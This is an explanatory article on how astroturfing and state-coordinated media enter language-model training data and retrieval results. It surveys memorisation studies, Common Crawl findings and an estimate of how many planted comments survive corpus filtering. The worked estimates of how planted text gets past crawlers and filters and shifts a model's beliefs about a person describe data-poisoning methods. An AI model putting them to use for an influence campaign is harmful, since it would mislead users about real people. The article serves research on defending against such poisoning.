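# How coordinated astroturfing in web text shapes what language models believe about people

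## What is a coordinated campaign, and how can its text reach a language model?

Astroturfing is organised messaging that hides its sponsor and poses as the spontaneous opinion of many independent people. The word is a pun on AstroTurf, a brand of artificial grass, because the campaign imitates a grassroots movement. Governments, companies and political parties have paid for astroturfing in comments under news stories, product reviews and articles under invented names. For most of astroturfing's history, only people read this text. It now also reaches large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because developers train them on text from the public web, including what campaigns have posted there.

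A coordinated campaign is a wider category than astroturfing and covers any text placed in many locations under common direction, whether or not the sponsor hides. A ministry that prints its views in its own newspaper is making open propaganda, which readers can discount. A company that buys a labelled advertisement is equally open, but it is astroturfing if it pays for fake customer reviews. Sincere mass opinion can look exactly like a campaign from outside, since the words seldom reveal whether someone ordered the posts. Ten thousand employees who post a slogan because their office told them to are astroturfing, while ten thousand fans who post the same slogan because they like it are not.

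State-coordinated media is news text that a government has scripted or selected. The government's role tends to be clear at first and harder to see as the text is copied. Readers of a party newspaper know whose paper it is, but when a regional portal copies an article without the byline, a language model trained on that copy gets the same text without the label identifying its source.

### The Chinese government's commenters

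Hidden campaigns are hard to measure, and the best-measured one came to light through a leak. In December 2014 an anonymous blogger released two years of email from the Internet Propaganda Office of Zhanggong, a district of about 470,000 people in southern China. For *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, King, Pan and Roberts (2017) extracted 43,757 posts from 2,341 of these emails. Local staff had sent in the posts as proof of finished assignments. More than 200 government agencies had contributed 99.3% of the posts, and the writers were nearly all public employees, probably posting as part of their jobs. The researchers found no sign that they were paid per post, although such commenters are called the "50c party" because people believed they earned fifty Chinese cents for each one.

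In the leaked posts, the commenters almost never argued or taunted foreign countries, although journalists, academics and Chinese internet users had assumed that they argued with the government's critics. About 80% of the posts were cheerleading (patriotic slogans, gratitude, tributes to martyrs), and another 14% offered praise or suggestions without disputing anything. King and colleagues also looked at posts by people whom other users had accused of belonging to the 50c party, and 65% of those did argue or taunt foreign countries, which means that the accusers were mostly looking for the wrong kind of text. Staff might have reported only their most cheerful work, so the researchers also downloaded 167,977 posts from the 498 accounts on Weibo, a Chinese microblogging site, that appeared in the archive. Cheerleading fell to 51% there and argument rose to 6%, which weakens the finding but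 doesn't overturn it.

The posts came in bursts. On the day of deadly riots in Shanshan, in the Xinjiang region, the district reported by eight in the evening that it had created hundreds of posts on subjects such as local economic development. King and colleagues infer from the timing that the posts were meant to change the subject whenever a crowd might form, though they grant that they cannot know the purpose of each burst. Their best-known number, about 448 million posts a year, is an estimate for all of China extrapolated from one district's leak, so it is less reliable than the counts inside the archive.

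Two details matter for language models. First, where the archive gave a location, 53% of the posts were comments on government websites and the rest were on commercial ones, so much of this text sat on ordinary web pages beside official news. Second, praise without argument repeatedly puts favourable wording next to a name while containing very little that a fact-checker could mark as false.

### Text for people and text for machines

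Unlike a comment meant for people, which has to reach them at the right time, text meant for machines can be long, dull and unread, provided that a crawler or search tool can find it. Observers have suspected that the Pravda network, a large group of sites that republish pro-Russian news, aims its text at machines. Two cases from August 2026 drew similar suspicion, but in both, some of the headlines were stronger than the documents support.

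The Hanover Institute for Public Policy is a website that publishes unsigned reports on antisemitism and on Israel's conduct in Gaza. Its sponsorship is documented because US law requires firms that do publicity work for a foreign government to register with the Justice Department. In June 2026 a New York media company, Piro, filed the U.S. Department of Justice's *Exhibit A to Registration Statement* (2026) and named Israel's government advertising agency, LaPam, as the government body behind the contract. The German arm of the advertising group Havas was the intermediary. The accompanying work order is for a "Digital Storytelling Pilot" worth $900,000, including $400,000 for video production. Piro stated that the work might include communications "intended to influence the U.S. public". Neither the form nor the work order mentions chatbots.

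A second order, in July, was for $100,000 of "fact-based content" on behalf of Israel's Foreign Ministry. The Jerusalem Post reviewed the filings and noted that they do not tie either sum exclusively to Hanover or prove that Israel paid the full amount. Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* treats the $900,000 as money already received, which the filings do not show.

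Hanover appears to write for chatbots, though this is an inference. Responsible Statecraft reports that Piro advertises a service called "AI Story Optimization", and that one of its founders, Daniel Rosenberg, promoted the firm on LinkedIn by describing months spent reverse-engineering how chatbots build their answers. Politis' *Politico Probe Examines Israeli Effort to Shape AI Responses on Gaza* reports that Politico found a copy of Hanover's homepage on the website of a company that sells visibility in AI answers. The institute also released more than thirty reports a day on 12 and 13 August, which suggests chatbots as the audience because few people, if any, would probably read that many.

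Hanover Institute's *Do Large Language Models Have Racial Bias?* (2026), which is among the material filed with the Justice Department, uses questions as headings and answers most of them in the first sentence below. It reports that attempts to draw antisemitic content succeeded 0% of the time with one model and 76% with another, and it repeats these figures in the key findings, the body, the conclusion and a list of frequently asked questions. A program that extracts single passages from pages would find the answer in any of these places. But websites have used this layout for years to climb Google's rankings, and an analyst at NewsGuard, a company that tracks disinformation, named both search engines and chatbots as the likely channel. Rosenberg told Politico that the purpose was to put accurate, sourced facts on the public record. 404 Media titled its article *Israel Is Running a Synthetic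 Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results*, but wrote in the text only that the site "appears designed" to feed language models.

Another Israeli contractor, Clock Tower X, has a contract that explicitly calls for websites and content to deliver "framing results on GPT conversations", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT*.

Strictly speaking, Hanover is a coordinated campaign with a disclosed sponsor. It describes itself as government-funded and does not claim to be independent, although its name and design imitate an ordinary American think tank. The disclosure on the filed report is a short notice at the foot of the page.

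The second case is astroturfing in the strict sense. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the International Burke Institute, a website that presents itself as an expert community in Israel and publishes a "sovereignty index" flattering to Russia. OpenAI banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that it judged very likely Russian. The operators had used ChatGPT to write social media posts promoting the site, and had told it to remove any linguistic trace of Russian. The site's articles did not come from OpenAI's models. Of the 36 articles OpenAI sampled, 34 were copied from other people's work, some under the wrong author's name. OpenAI could not determine how the operators were related to several real people in Israel who seem to have represented the institute. The institute has disputed press coverage of the findings.

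The operators used ChatGPT as a tool, and nothing in OpenAI's account indicates that it was the target. The headline of TechRadar's *OpenAI says it took down a malicious Russian plan to spread misinformation* continues with the words "on ChatGPT", which suggests the reverse. Brandt's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* reports that Meta, the owner of Facebook, found the operators had tried to place fabricated papers by fictitious authors on genuine academic hosting sites. Developers value such sites as sources of training text, so the papers could have ended up in training data, whatever the operators intended.

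### One comment's path into a training set

Suppose that the town of Brackwater has a mayor, Odile Tarrant, and that her office secretly hires a firm to post 2,000 comments under news stories. They vary a little, but most contain the sentence "Mayor Tarrant is honest and Brackwater is lucky to have her." (Town, mayor and comment are inventions.)

The text must first be captured by a crawler, a program that requests web pages and saves what comes back. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive of such pages that covers a large sample of the web but far from all of it. If the news site loads its comments with a script after the page opens, the saved copy may contain the article but not the comments. The crawler can also miss comments if the site requires a login or asks crawlers to stay out.

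The next step is text extraction, in which software strips the menus, advertisements and footers from the saved page and keeps what looks like the main text. Some extractors also discard comment sections. If Tarrant's comment gets through, it usually becomes a paragraph at the end of the article, perhaps without the username and date that might have made a human reader suspicious. Extraction also tends to remove sponsorship notices at the foot of a page, like Hanover's.

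Filters then remove pages in the wrong language, pages full of symbols or repeated lines, and pages that a quality classifier scores poorly. They generally evaluate whole pages, so a comment is more likely to be kept if it appears under a respectable article. Ordinary filters don't check whether commenters believe what they write.

After that, developers remove duplicates. Exact copies are easy to find. Near-duplicates, which share most of their wording, need an approximate comparison, typically of the overlapping short word sequences in two documents. If developers compare whole documents, two different news stories with the same comment beneath them both stay in the data, and so does the repeated comment. A method that looks for repeated sentences or long repeated strings would find the comment and remove it.

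The inclusion probability is the chance that a text placed on a web page ends up in the finished pretraining corpus, the large body of text from which a model first learns. It is a product of the steps, each taken on condition that the text survived the one before:

p = p(crawl) × p(extraction) × p(filtering) × p(duplicate removal)

With made-up values of 0.5, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, p is 0.03, so about 60 of 2,000 comments would reach the corpus on average. The actual number could be very different, because comments on the same site are kept or lost together. If the firm posted everything on a single site that loads its comments by script, none would reach the corpus.

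### What repetition does to a name

Pretraining consists of one exercise, repeated trillions of times. The model receives the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The training program then looks up the token that really followed and computes a penalty:

loss = −log p(actual next token | preceding text)

The lower the probability the model gave the real token, the larger the penalty. After each batch of text, the program adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, so that the penalty would have been slightly smaller. The penalty does not depend on whether the text is true. For any opening, the average penalty is lowest when the predicted probabilities match how often each token follows that opening in the corpus.

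Suppose the opening "Mayor Tarrant is" occurs 40 times in the corpus without the campaign, followed by "honest" 4 times, "corrupt" 6 times and something else 30 times. The ideal prediction gives "honest" 10% and "corrupt" 15%. With the 60 surviving comments added, "honest" follows in 64 cases out of 100, and "corrupt" drops to 6%. For a politician with the same proportions but 40,000 occurrences, those 60 comments would raise "honest" only from 10% to about 10.1%.

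A data void is a subject on which so little reliable text exists that a few sources dominate. A small-town mayor is usually such a subject. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) describes chatbots repeating falsehoods that Russia, China and Iran had planted in data voids.

The arithmetic is only a first approximation, because real models do not keep a table of counts. A model uses the same weights for every sentence, so a change in how it completes "Mayor Tarrant is" can also change how it completes "the mayor of Brackwater has a reputation for", even though no comment contained that phrase. For the same reason, other text can weaken the change. Experiments are needed to measure how much repetition affects a real model.

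Pretraining produces a base model, which does little besides continue text. Developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training, in which they train it further on example conversations and on ratings of its answers. Tarrant's comment plays no direct part at this stage. Post-training may well teach the model to answer questions about politicians cautiously, but this can hide an association without removing it.

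A memorisation test is a rough check on whether a text was in the corpus. The tester gives the model the start of a known text and sees whether it produces the rest. If the model completes "Mayor Tarrant is honest and Brackwater" with "is lucky to have her", the sentence was probably in the corpus. A failure is much weaker evidence that the text was absent, because models cannot reproduce most text that appeared only once or twice in training.

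### Two routes to an answer

Besides training, text can reach a model's answer through retrieval, in which the system fetches web pages when someone asks a question and answers from them. A search tool picks a handful of pages, and the system adds passages from them to the model's input along with the question. The model then predicts the next tokens as usual, without any change to its weights. A page can affect answers this way within days of going online, but the effect ends once the page disappears from the search results. Training takes months to show results, which can outlast the page.

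The chatbot tests of Hanover's material concern this second route. Politico asked ChatGPT neutral questions and found that it cited the institute. When The Jerusalem Post asked whether the Israeli army is the world's most moral, the search assistant Perplexity relied heavily on Hanover. Claude and Gemini did not cite it, and Grok gave no sources. These tests covered only a few questions, products and days. A citation in August to a site that began publishing in earnest that month almost certainly comes from retrieval, and it doesn't show whether any model has learned from the site in training. Press accounts often fail to distinguish retrieval from training. Responsible Statecraft, for instance, passes on a report that chatbots had been "successfully trained" on Clock Tower X's websites.

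### Three ways to measure a judgment

Researchers who want to know what a model's training has done to its view of Mayor Tarrant have three main options.

Researchers can ask an open question ("Tell me about Mayor Tarrant"), collect many answers and score each for valence, meaning how favourable it is towards her. Human raters or a second model can do the scoring. This method is the closest to what a user would see, but the results are noisy and depend on the scorer. An assistant that tends to give balanced answers may also produce bland ones, whatever the model has learned about her.

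Or they can skip the answers and read the probabilities. Given "Mayor Tarrant is", they compare two completions:

log p("honest") − log p("corrupt")

In the counting example, the relative likelihood (in natural logarithms) rises from −0.4 before the campaign to +2.4 after it. This measure works on base models and can detect a shift too small to change any answer. However, many commercial models do not expose the probabilities it requires. Some words are also more common than others, so a single figure means little unless it is compared with the figure for the same model before the campaign text or for another name.

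In a forced choice, the researcher asks whether Tarrant is honest or corrupt and accepts only one of those two words as an answer. The results are easy to count and to compare between models. But the format forces a verdict that the model might never have volunteered, and many models favour the first option, so a careful tester swaps the order and rewords the question. These checks also help show whether the model has a "belief", meaning a stable tendency to assert or favour a claim across differently worded questions, with no implication of inner experience. A model that picks "honest" only when it is the first option has no belief in this sense about whether Tarrant is honest.

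## Has campaign text been found in training data?

Researchers have found text from state campaigns in Common Crawl, in a large open training corpus, and in the text commercial models produce when given the start of a sentence. Each of these findings needs its own evidence. If a page is in a crawl, a crawler saved something from its address, though possibly only an empty template. If a text is in a corpus, it also got through extraction, filtering and duplicate removal, and a model trained on the whole corpus has processed it. If a model has memorised a text, the model learned its wording well enough to reproduce it.

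Nearly all the evidence of campaign text in training data is about governments. Researchers have to start with text they can already attribute to a campaign, and state newspapers and propaganda sites supply far more of it than secret comment or review campaigns do.

### Pages in Common Crawl

The Pravda network's sites have used AI tools to publish millions of items of pro-Kremlin propaganda. The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, searched the Common Crawl web archive for the network's pages and reported the results in *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026). In November 2024, the archive held only 37 pages from the English-language site, which had been growing since 2023. A year later it held about 40,000, and the site itself had grown even faster.

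Pravda's operators publish a sitemap, a list of the site's page addresses, so a crawler doesn't have to find the pages link by link. DFRLab considers the network almost certainly intended to influence language models, but the sitemap is weak evidence of that because most publishers who want search traffic offer one. DFRLab also predicts that the archived pages will almost certainly skew future models on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy, but it did not test this. A monthly crawl contains roughly two billion pages, so the 40,000 archived pages would make up at most one page in 50,000, though they could still matter in a data void, a topic that few other pages cover.

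Web design seems to have kept Glassbridge's articles out of Common Crawl. Glassbridge, which Google's threat analysts described in 2024, is a group of linked Chinese public relations firms that distribute Chinese state media under other names. Common Crawl has indexed many of its sites, but their articles load by JavaScript after the page opens, and Common Crawl's bot saves the raw page without running scripts. DFRLab checked several of the saved pages and found no article text in any of them, so counting indexed addresses would overstate how much of Glassbridge's text is in the archive.

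*An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (2025) found content from 325 of 326 Chinese government and state media domains in Common Crawl, according to a summary by Lantern, which makes software for getting around internet censorship. The crawler can evidently reach these sites easily. But as with the smaller counts, the number of domains doesn't show how much text each one contributed or how much of it developers kept.

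### Chinese state text in a finished corpus

Researchers have to search a corpus to find out what text remains after cleaning. Waight, Yang and colleagues did this in *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, May 2026), using two collections of state-coordinated media. One contained 530,694 articles based on central government scripts and printed in Chinese party and commercial newspapers between 2012 and 2022. Some of the same researchers had identified these articles in earlier work by tracing them back to the scripts. The other contained 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches users "Xi Jinping Thought" and shows them officially approved content. The scripted articles are closer to astroturfing because they appeared in many newspapers as if each had written its own, whereas the app's purpose is openly stated.

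The researchers compared both collections with the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open multilingual corpus that its creators made by cleaning and deduplicating several datasets derived from Common Crawl. It has about 189.5 million Chinese documents. For each one, software counted every sequence of five consecutive words and computed the cosine similarity between these counts and those of the state articles. If no sequence occurs twice in the same document, the measure reduces to:

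similarity = shared sequences / √(sequences in A × sequences in B)

Waight and colleagues counted a document as a match if it scored 0.2 or above. If a state article has 400 five-word sequences, a page that contains only that article scores 1. A page with 10,000 sequences that includes the whole article scores 400 / √(400 × 10,000), or exactly 0.2, so it just qualifies. A page with 400 sequences, 60 of them copied from the article, scores 0.15 and doesn't count.

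To check the threshold, two research assistants read pairs of documents and judged whether one had copied from the other or both had copied from a third. Among pairs scoring between 0.2 and 0.3, the lowest range that counted as a match, one assistant saw copying in 85.6% and the other in 94.8%. Some matches are therefore probably accidental, but too few to change the overall finding.

The search matched 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX. Among documents that contained keywords for political leaders and institutions, the rate ranged from 3.28% to 23.98% and was highest for plenums of the Communist Party's Central Committee. Documents about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate. *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, a companion page, adds that the rate was highest, at 2.1%, in mC4, one of the datasets used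 to make CulturaX and itself a common source of training text.

In the most widely repeated comparison, documents matching state-coordinated text were about 41 times as numerous as documents from the Chinese-language Wikipedia's web address. But this counts state wording found anywhere on the web and Wikipedia text found only on Wikipedia's own site, even though other sites copy Wikipedia too. For a fairer comparison in their supplement, Waight and colleagues searched CulturaX for the text of 745,640 Wikipedia articles, using the same method and threshold. These matched 0.13% of documents, which makes state-coordinated text about 12 times as common. That ratio is still large, given that the state and Wikipedia collections were of similar size.

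Only 12.2% of matched documents came from a known Chinese government or news domain, though this was higher than the 7.64% share among all Chinese documents in the corpus. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the researchers' list of 3,383 news websites can't be complete. The ten domains with the most matches included the site of the state news agency Xinhua and one owned by the Communist Party's Beijing committee, but also the sites of a biotechnology company and a machine manufacturer, and a site for reading fiction.

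Some of this text comes from newspapers that have to print the scripts. Waight and colleagues think a more common cause is the spread of standard official language across the Chinese internet, as people and organisations adopt phrases that the state has established. Most matched pages shared only some passages with a state article rather than reprinting it. Many had no single subject, because a saved web page often mixes several items. The 1.64% therefore measures how far the state's wording has spread, not the number of pages the government planted. For example, a town council's annual report that copies a party formula adds to the total even if the council is not taking part in any campaign.

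The number could also be too low, since the two collections cover only part of what the Chinese state writes or orders. When the researchers searched for more than seven million Xinhua articles and nearly ten years of transcripts from the main state television news, they found the same pattern at higher rates. The method is also poor at finding short texts. The comment "Mayor Tarrant is honest and Brackwater is lucky to have her" has seven five-word sequences. On a page with 700 such sequences, it would score 7 / √(7 × 700), or 0.1, and the search would miss it. Study 1 therefore provides good evidence about articles and official phrases but little about comment campaigns.

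### What models can reproduce

CulturaX is public, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish their training data. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* acknowledges that companies could have noticed the state-coordinated text and removed it. Outsiders have to infer whether they did from the models' output.

DFRLab looked for memorised campaign text on a small scale in Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024. It used the base model because post-training can hide what a model has memorised. One test used a January 2023 article by RT, the Russian state broadcaster, that repeated the Kremlin's false story about American biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine. Given the opening, Llama produced the rest almost verbatim. DFRLab considers the likely reason to be that Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times in 2023. This may be only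 part of the reason, because Meta removes duplicates before training, so Llama may have processed fewer than 17 of those copies, and other websites may have carried the article too.

Llama also reproduced a press release from CGTN, China's international television channel, about a documentary on the Iraq War. Glassbridge's domains host paid press releases as well as articles, and these load without JavaScript, so Common Crawl can save them. But the commercial distributor PR Newswire carried the same release, so Llama could have learned it from there instead. Both texts were almost certainly in Llama's training data, but neither result shows which copy Llama was trained on.

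DFRLab chose these texts by hand and had no comparison group, so it is unclear whether Llama would recite an ordinary news article just as well. Waight and colleagues included a comparison in their second study, which tested five commercial models: GPT-3.5 Instruct, GPT-4 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, and Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet from Anthropic.

The researchers first needed phrases that a model would probably have memorised if the source was in its training data. They used lasso regression, a statistical method that keeps only the most useful predictors, to pick 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguished state-coordinated articles from other Chinese web text, and another 1,000 that best distinguished the other text. They then gave each model the first ten words of a phrase and asked it to continue. The temperature was set to zero, so the model picked the most probable token at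 every step.

The researchers counted a completion as memorised if its edit distance from the real ending, divided by the length of the longer of the two texts, was below 0.4. Edit distance is the number of characters one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the completion into the real ending. This limit is fairly generous, since a completion could get more than a third of the characters wrong and still pass. At a limit of 0.2, the rates fell by about half.

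Each model completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state-coordinated phrases, excluding refusals. The researchers had chosen the phrases that models were most likely to complete, and randomly chosen sentences would have scored much lower. The percentages therefore don't measure the share of state media in the training data or the share of state media that a model has memorized.

The comparison phrases are needed because a model that knows Chinese well can finish many stock phrases without having memorised any particular text. They include website boilerplate, such as the notice that a site has reprinted an article to spread information and does not endorse its views. The models completed the state phrases at least as often as the comparison phrases.

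Perhaps the state phrases were just easier to guess. To check, Waight and colleagues looked up each ten-word opening in a random 5% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, recorded every ending that followed it, and calculated the entropy:

H = −Σ p(ending) × log p(ending)

Here p(ending) is the share of an opening's occurrences that have that ending. If an opening always has the same ending, H is zero and anyone who knows the language well could guess the rest. H rises as endings become more numerous and more evenly spread. The median H was 0.836 for the state phrases and 0.002 for the comparison phrases. Only 6.5% of the state openings had a single ending, compared with 44% of the comparison openings. The state phrases were harder to guess from ordinary web text, yet the models completed them at least as often as the comparison phrases.

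This makes guesswork an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show that the models had trained on whole state articles, because a model could have picked up a party slogan from thousands of pages that merely quote it. Waight and colleagues therefore ran a harder test with 6,499 scripted articles that at least thirty newspapers had printed on the same day. They took three consecutive sentences at random from each article, gave five models the first half of the passage, and found 50 near-copies of the second half. Claude 3 Opus produced 26 of them and Claude 3 Sonnet only one. Near-copies were very rare across the roughly 32,000 attempts, and the researchers present them only as proof that such cases exist.

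Some of the fifty are weaker evidence of training than they appear. Four of the five models reproduced Xi Jinping's message of condolence to Vladimir Putin, sent after an airliner caught fire in Moscow, closely enough to count. The list also includes Xi's message to Lebanon's president after the Beirut explosion, which has nearly the same wording. A model that had learned the usual wording of such messages could have completed either one within the limit of 0.4 without having trained on it. Other cases are hard to explain that way. Claude 3 Opus reproduced the second half of a passage on the training of legal officials exactly, so it had almost certainly trained on that passage, though possibly from a copy outside the newspapers.

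### The test on newer models

The five models were old by the time the paper appeared, so the researchers repeated the test on ten newer ones, listed on the companion page *Memorization Evidence*. Seven are from American companies (Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, GPT-5.4 and 5.5, Grok 4 and 4.3, and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and three are from Chinese companies (DeepSeek V3.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3-Max). Messing, a co-author, writes that the newer models completed the phrases at much higher rates than the older ones, and that rates for state phrases remained at or above those for general web text.

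Larger models generally memorise more, so a rise was to be expected. But some of it may come from changes in the method. The researchers explicitly told the newer models to continue the text without comment, because some of them, Gemini in particular, had responded with remarks in English about the phrase. They also let the newer models write up to 256 tokens, compared with 64 for the older ones. And they now searched the whole completion for the stretch that best matched the real ending, instead of checking only the beginning. They rescored the older models in the same way, but a longer completion has more chances to produce a match. Comparing state phrases with ordinary phrases within one model is safer, since both kinds went through the same procedure.

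The result matters more for the American models than for the three Chinese ones, where it is hardly surprising. It suggests that the American models' developers had not removed this text from newer training data, or had removed too little to make a visible difference.

### When a model does not reproduce a text

Some of DFRLab's tests with Llama failed, and these are harder to interpret. Doppelgänger, a long-running Russian operation best known for imitating the websites of Western newspapers, also runs its own news site, Reliable Russian News. Common Crawl archived nearly 10,000 of the site's pages during 2023, but DFRLab could not get Llama to reproduce any of its content. DFRLab concluded that Doppelgänger had made little progress in compromising language models, and that developers do not necessarily train on every page Common Crawl archives.

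The second conclusion is surely right, because Meta filters and deduplicates its data, but the failed test is poor evidence for either conclusion. Meta's filters may have removed the site, or Llama may have trained on all of it and still be unable to reproduce it. Waight and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, can be made to reproduce about 1% of its training data. Larger models can reproduce more, and repeated text is easier to extract, but memorisation tests will still miss most of any model's training data.

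The result also depends on how the tester samples from the model. Suppose a model gives each of the next twenty tokens of an article a probability of 90%. A tester who always takes the most probable token will get the text back every time. One who draws tokens at random according to their probabilities will get all twenty right only about 12% of the time (0.9 to the power of 20). And if a wrong token is slightly more probable than the right one at some point, the first tester may never see the rest, even if the model would have continued correctly after the right token. *The archai of palimpsestic memorization* criticises yes-or-no tests because they depend on the sampling procedure and treat a near miss the same as a complete failure.

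A campaign may not need a model to memorise its text. Sixty differently worded comments could shift a model's predictions about Mayor Tarrant even if it cannot recite a sentence from any of them. Nor does a model that can complete a party's slogan necessarily favour the party. Testing whether training on state text changes a model's judgments requires a different kind of experiment, which Waight and colleagues ran in their third study.

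The failure with Glassbridge's articles occurred because the archive never held their text. DFRLab could not run a meaningful test on the Pravda network because Llama 3.1's training data ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles and almost a year before Common Crawl began to collect them in quantity. Chatbots have cited Pravda pages, but they can do that through a web search. To show that a model has trained on Pravda's text, researchers would need a large base model with a later cutoff, or a developer willing to let them search its corpus.

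## How much of a comment campaign survives the making of a training set?

In one simulation, about 4% of the comments on crawled pages ended up in a finished English-language corpus. Researchers have to simulate this because they can seldom identify secretly commissioned comments in a corpus the way Waight and colleagues identified state articles.

The simulation comes from Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. Their method, HALFLIFE, estimates the inclusion probability of text that an outsider plants on other people's web pages. They applied it to the filters behind Dolma 3, an open corpus that the Allen Institute for AI, an American research institute, built to train its Olmo 3 models. HALFLIFE multiplies three probabilities:

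P(included) = P(injectable) × P(captured | injectable) × P(not filtered | captured, injectable)

The vertical bar means "given that," so each factor applies only to pages that got through the earlier steps, as in the formula for Mayor Tarrant's comments.

### From a crawled page to a training document

A page is injectable if an outsider can place text on it. Graf and colleagues searched the code of 181,857 pages from a December 2025 Common Crawl release for traces of comment systems, such as the one in WordPress, a popular program for running websites. They found such traces on 3.4% of the pages.

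That probably overestimates where a campaign could post. A site may block automated posting in ways a saved page doesn't show, and the formula doesn't account for moderators who delete a comment before the crawler arrives. In a larger sample in the paper's appendix, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comment systems (23%) accepted comments without an account. If a campaign couldn't post on the other pages, the first factor would fall to about 0.8%. But an account requirement is a small obstacle to a campaign that employs people, as the Chinese government's does.

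The second factor is the chance that the comment survives text extraction. To measure this without posting on real websites, Graf and colleagues replaced comments in the saved pages with their own text, which averaged 37.5 words, and ran the extraction program used to make Dolma 3. The planted text survived in 71.9% of cases. They also posted comments on a private test site and confirmed that these appeared in the page's raw code, which is what Common Crawl saves.

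The 71.9% figure depends on how developers configure the software. Resiliparse, the program in question, has an option to treat comment sections as main content, according to its *HTML2Text* documentation page. Trafilatura, the program used to build another large open corpus, FineWeb, includes comments by default, though FineWeb's makers may have changed that setting.

The third factor combines three filters. The first applies simple rules to each page, such as limits on its length, its share of symbols and its internal repetition. It passed 28.8% of the pages. The second keeps only pages that a classifier rates as more than 65% likely to be English and that contain at least two very common English words. It passed 40.4% of the remaining pages. The third scores each page for quality and compares the score with a threshold for the page's topic. It passed 47.1% of the pages left after the second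 filter. Together the filters kept about 5.5% of the pages (0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471).

For a million crawled pages, the numbers work out as follows:

| Step | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Crawled pages | | 1,000,000 |
| Comment system detected | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Planted text survives extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Simple rules | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| English | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| Quality score | 47.1% | 1,300 |

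The result is 0.13% of crawled pages. The paper's introduction gives 0.15% without explaining the difference, which is small next to the other uncertainties.

The language filter accounts for much of the loss, probably because most crawled pages aren't in English. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, found that only 28.1% of a raw Common Crawl sample was in English. More comments than average should therefore survive from a campaign that comments in English on English pages. If it lost nothing at this step and the other rates stayed the same, about 10% of its comments on crawled pages would survive instead of 4%. Almost no Chinese comments under Chinese articles would reach Dolma 3, and the estimate doesn't cover their chances of entering a Chinese corpus.

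### Documents, words and Wikipedia

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is about twice Wikipedia's 0.067% share of the documents in Dolma 3. The comparison overstates the amount of planted text, because a page counts as a whole document even if the campaign wrote only one comment on it.

If a 1,000-word page includes a 40-word planted comment, the whole page counts as an affected document, but only 4% of its words come from the campaign. If every document in the corpus were this long and 0.13% of them contained such a comment, the campaign would have written 0.0052% of the words, or about one in 19,000. All the words in a Wikipedia article come from Wikipedia, so at equal lengths Wikipedia's share would still be 0.067%, or 13 times the campaign's. When Graf and colleagues later trained models on planted comments, they set the dose as a share of tokens, not documents.

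The comparison is also skewed in the opposite direction, because the 0.13% is a share of pages in the raw crawl, while Wikipedia's 0.067% is a share of what remains after filtering. If the filters keep 5.5% of all pages, as they did of pages with planted comments, a million crawled pages become 55,000 documents, and the 1,300 with planted text make up about 2.4% of them. At 40 planted words per thousand in those documents, planted text is roughly 0.1% of all the words, slightly more than Wikipedia's share.

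But all these figures assume that someone has commented on every page with a comment system. A monthly crawl of about two billion pages would contain 68 million such pages. The Chinese government's estimated 448 million posts a year are on that scale, but no campaign by a company or a mayor would be.

For a campaign of ordinary size, the chance per comment is more useful. If the comment is already on the page when it is crawled, the first factor drops out and the chance is 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4%. Of the 2,000 comments praising the invented Mayor Tarrant, about 80 would reach the corpus if the crawler saved all the pages, and about 40 if it saved half. These figures are close to the 60 in the made-up example. As in that example, the actual number could be far from the average if all the comments were on one site.

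### Why the filters miss planted comments

Graf and colleagues found that 7.2% of pages passed the three filters with their original comments in place, compared with 5.5% of pages with planted text. They conclude that the planted text made no significant difference, although it reduced the share of pages that passed by about a quarter. In both cases, the filters removed more than nine in ten pages.

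The likely reason is that forty fluent words barely change the length, proportion of symbols or quality score of a long page. In a further test, revising the planted comments over several rounds did not significantly increase their survival, which fits this explanation.

Even deliberately harmful text gets through filters about as often as ordinary text. Zhang and colleagues took texts that researchers had altered to change a model's behaviour in three published data-poisoning attacks, and compared them with the unaltered originals. Survival rates differed by at most 6.4 percentage points. The attacks did not involve politicians' reputations, but a filter that lets through text designed to corrupt a model is unlikely to remove polite praise of a politician.

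Graf and colleagues also removed duplicate documents, but this did not affect whether comments survived, since a shared comment doesn't make two news stories duplicates. Their pages came from a single crawl, however, so the test could not show the full effect of duplicate removal on a complete corpus. Dolma 3 combines 104 crawls, and its makers discarded about three-quarters of their filtered web pages as duplicates. A comment that Common Crawl saved ten times on the same page would probably end up in the corpus once.

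### Advertisements

Anyone with money can also put text on other people's pages by buying advertisements. Graf and colleagues tested programmatic advertisements, which an automated auction selects while the page loads, and found that practically none of their text reaches a corpus.

They examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 pages in Common Crawl. About 93% were empty placeholders, because the advertisements load by script, as Glassbridge's articles do, and so never reach Common Crawl. Most of the rest could not be classified, 0.15% were image banners, and none contained a text advertisement.

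Some crawlers do run scripts, so the researchers loaded 10,000 of the pages again in a real browser. Most of the slots now filled, but 76% of them displayed the advertisement in a frame from another website. Browsers keep the contents of these frames separate from the surrounding page, so a program that extracts the page's text doesn't get the advertisement. Another 5.6% of slots put text on the page itself, but this text was either topic suggestions that Google had generated for unsold slots or stray pieces of code.

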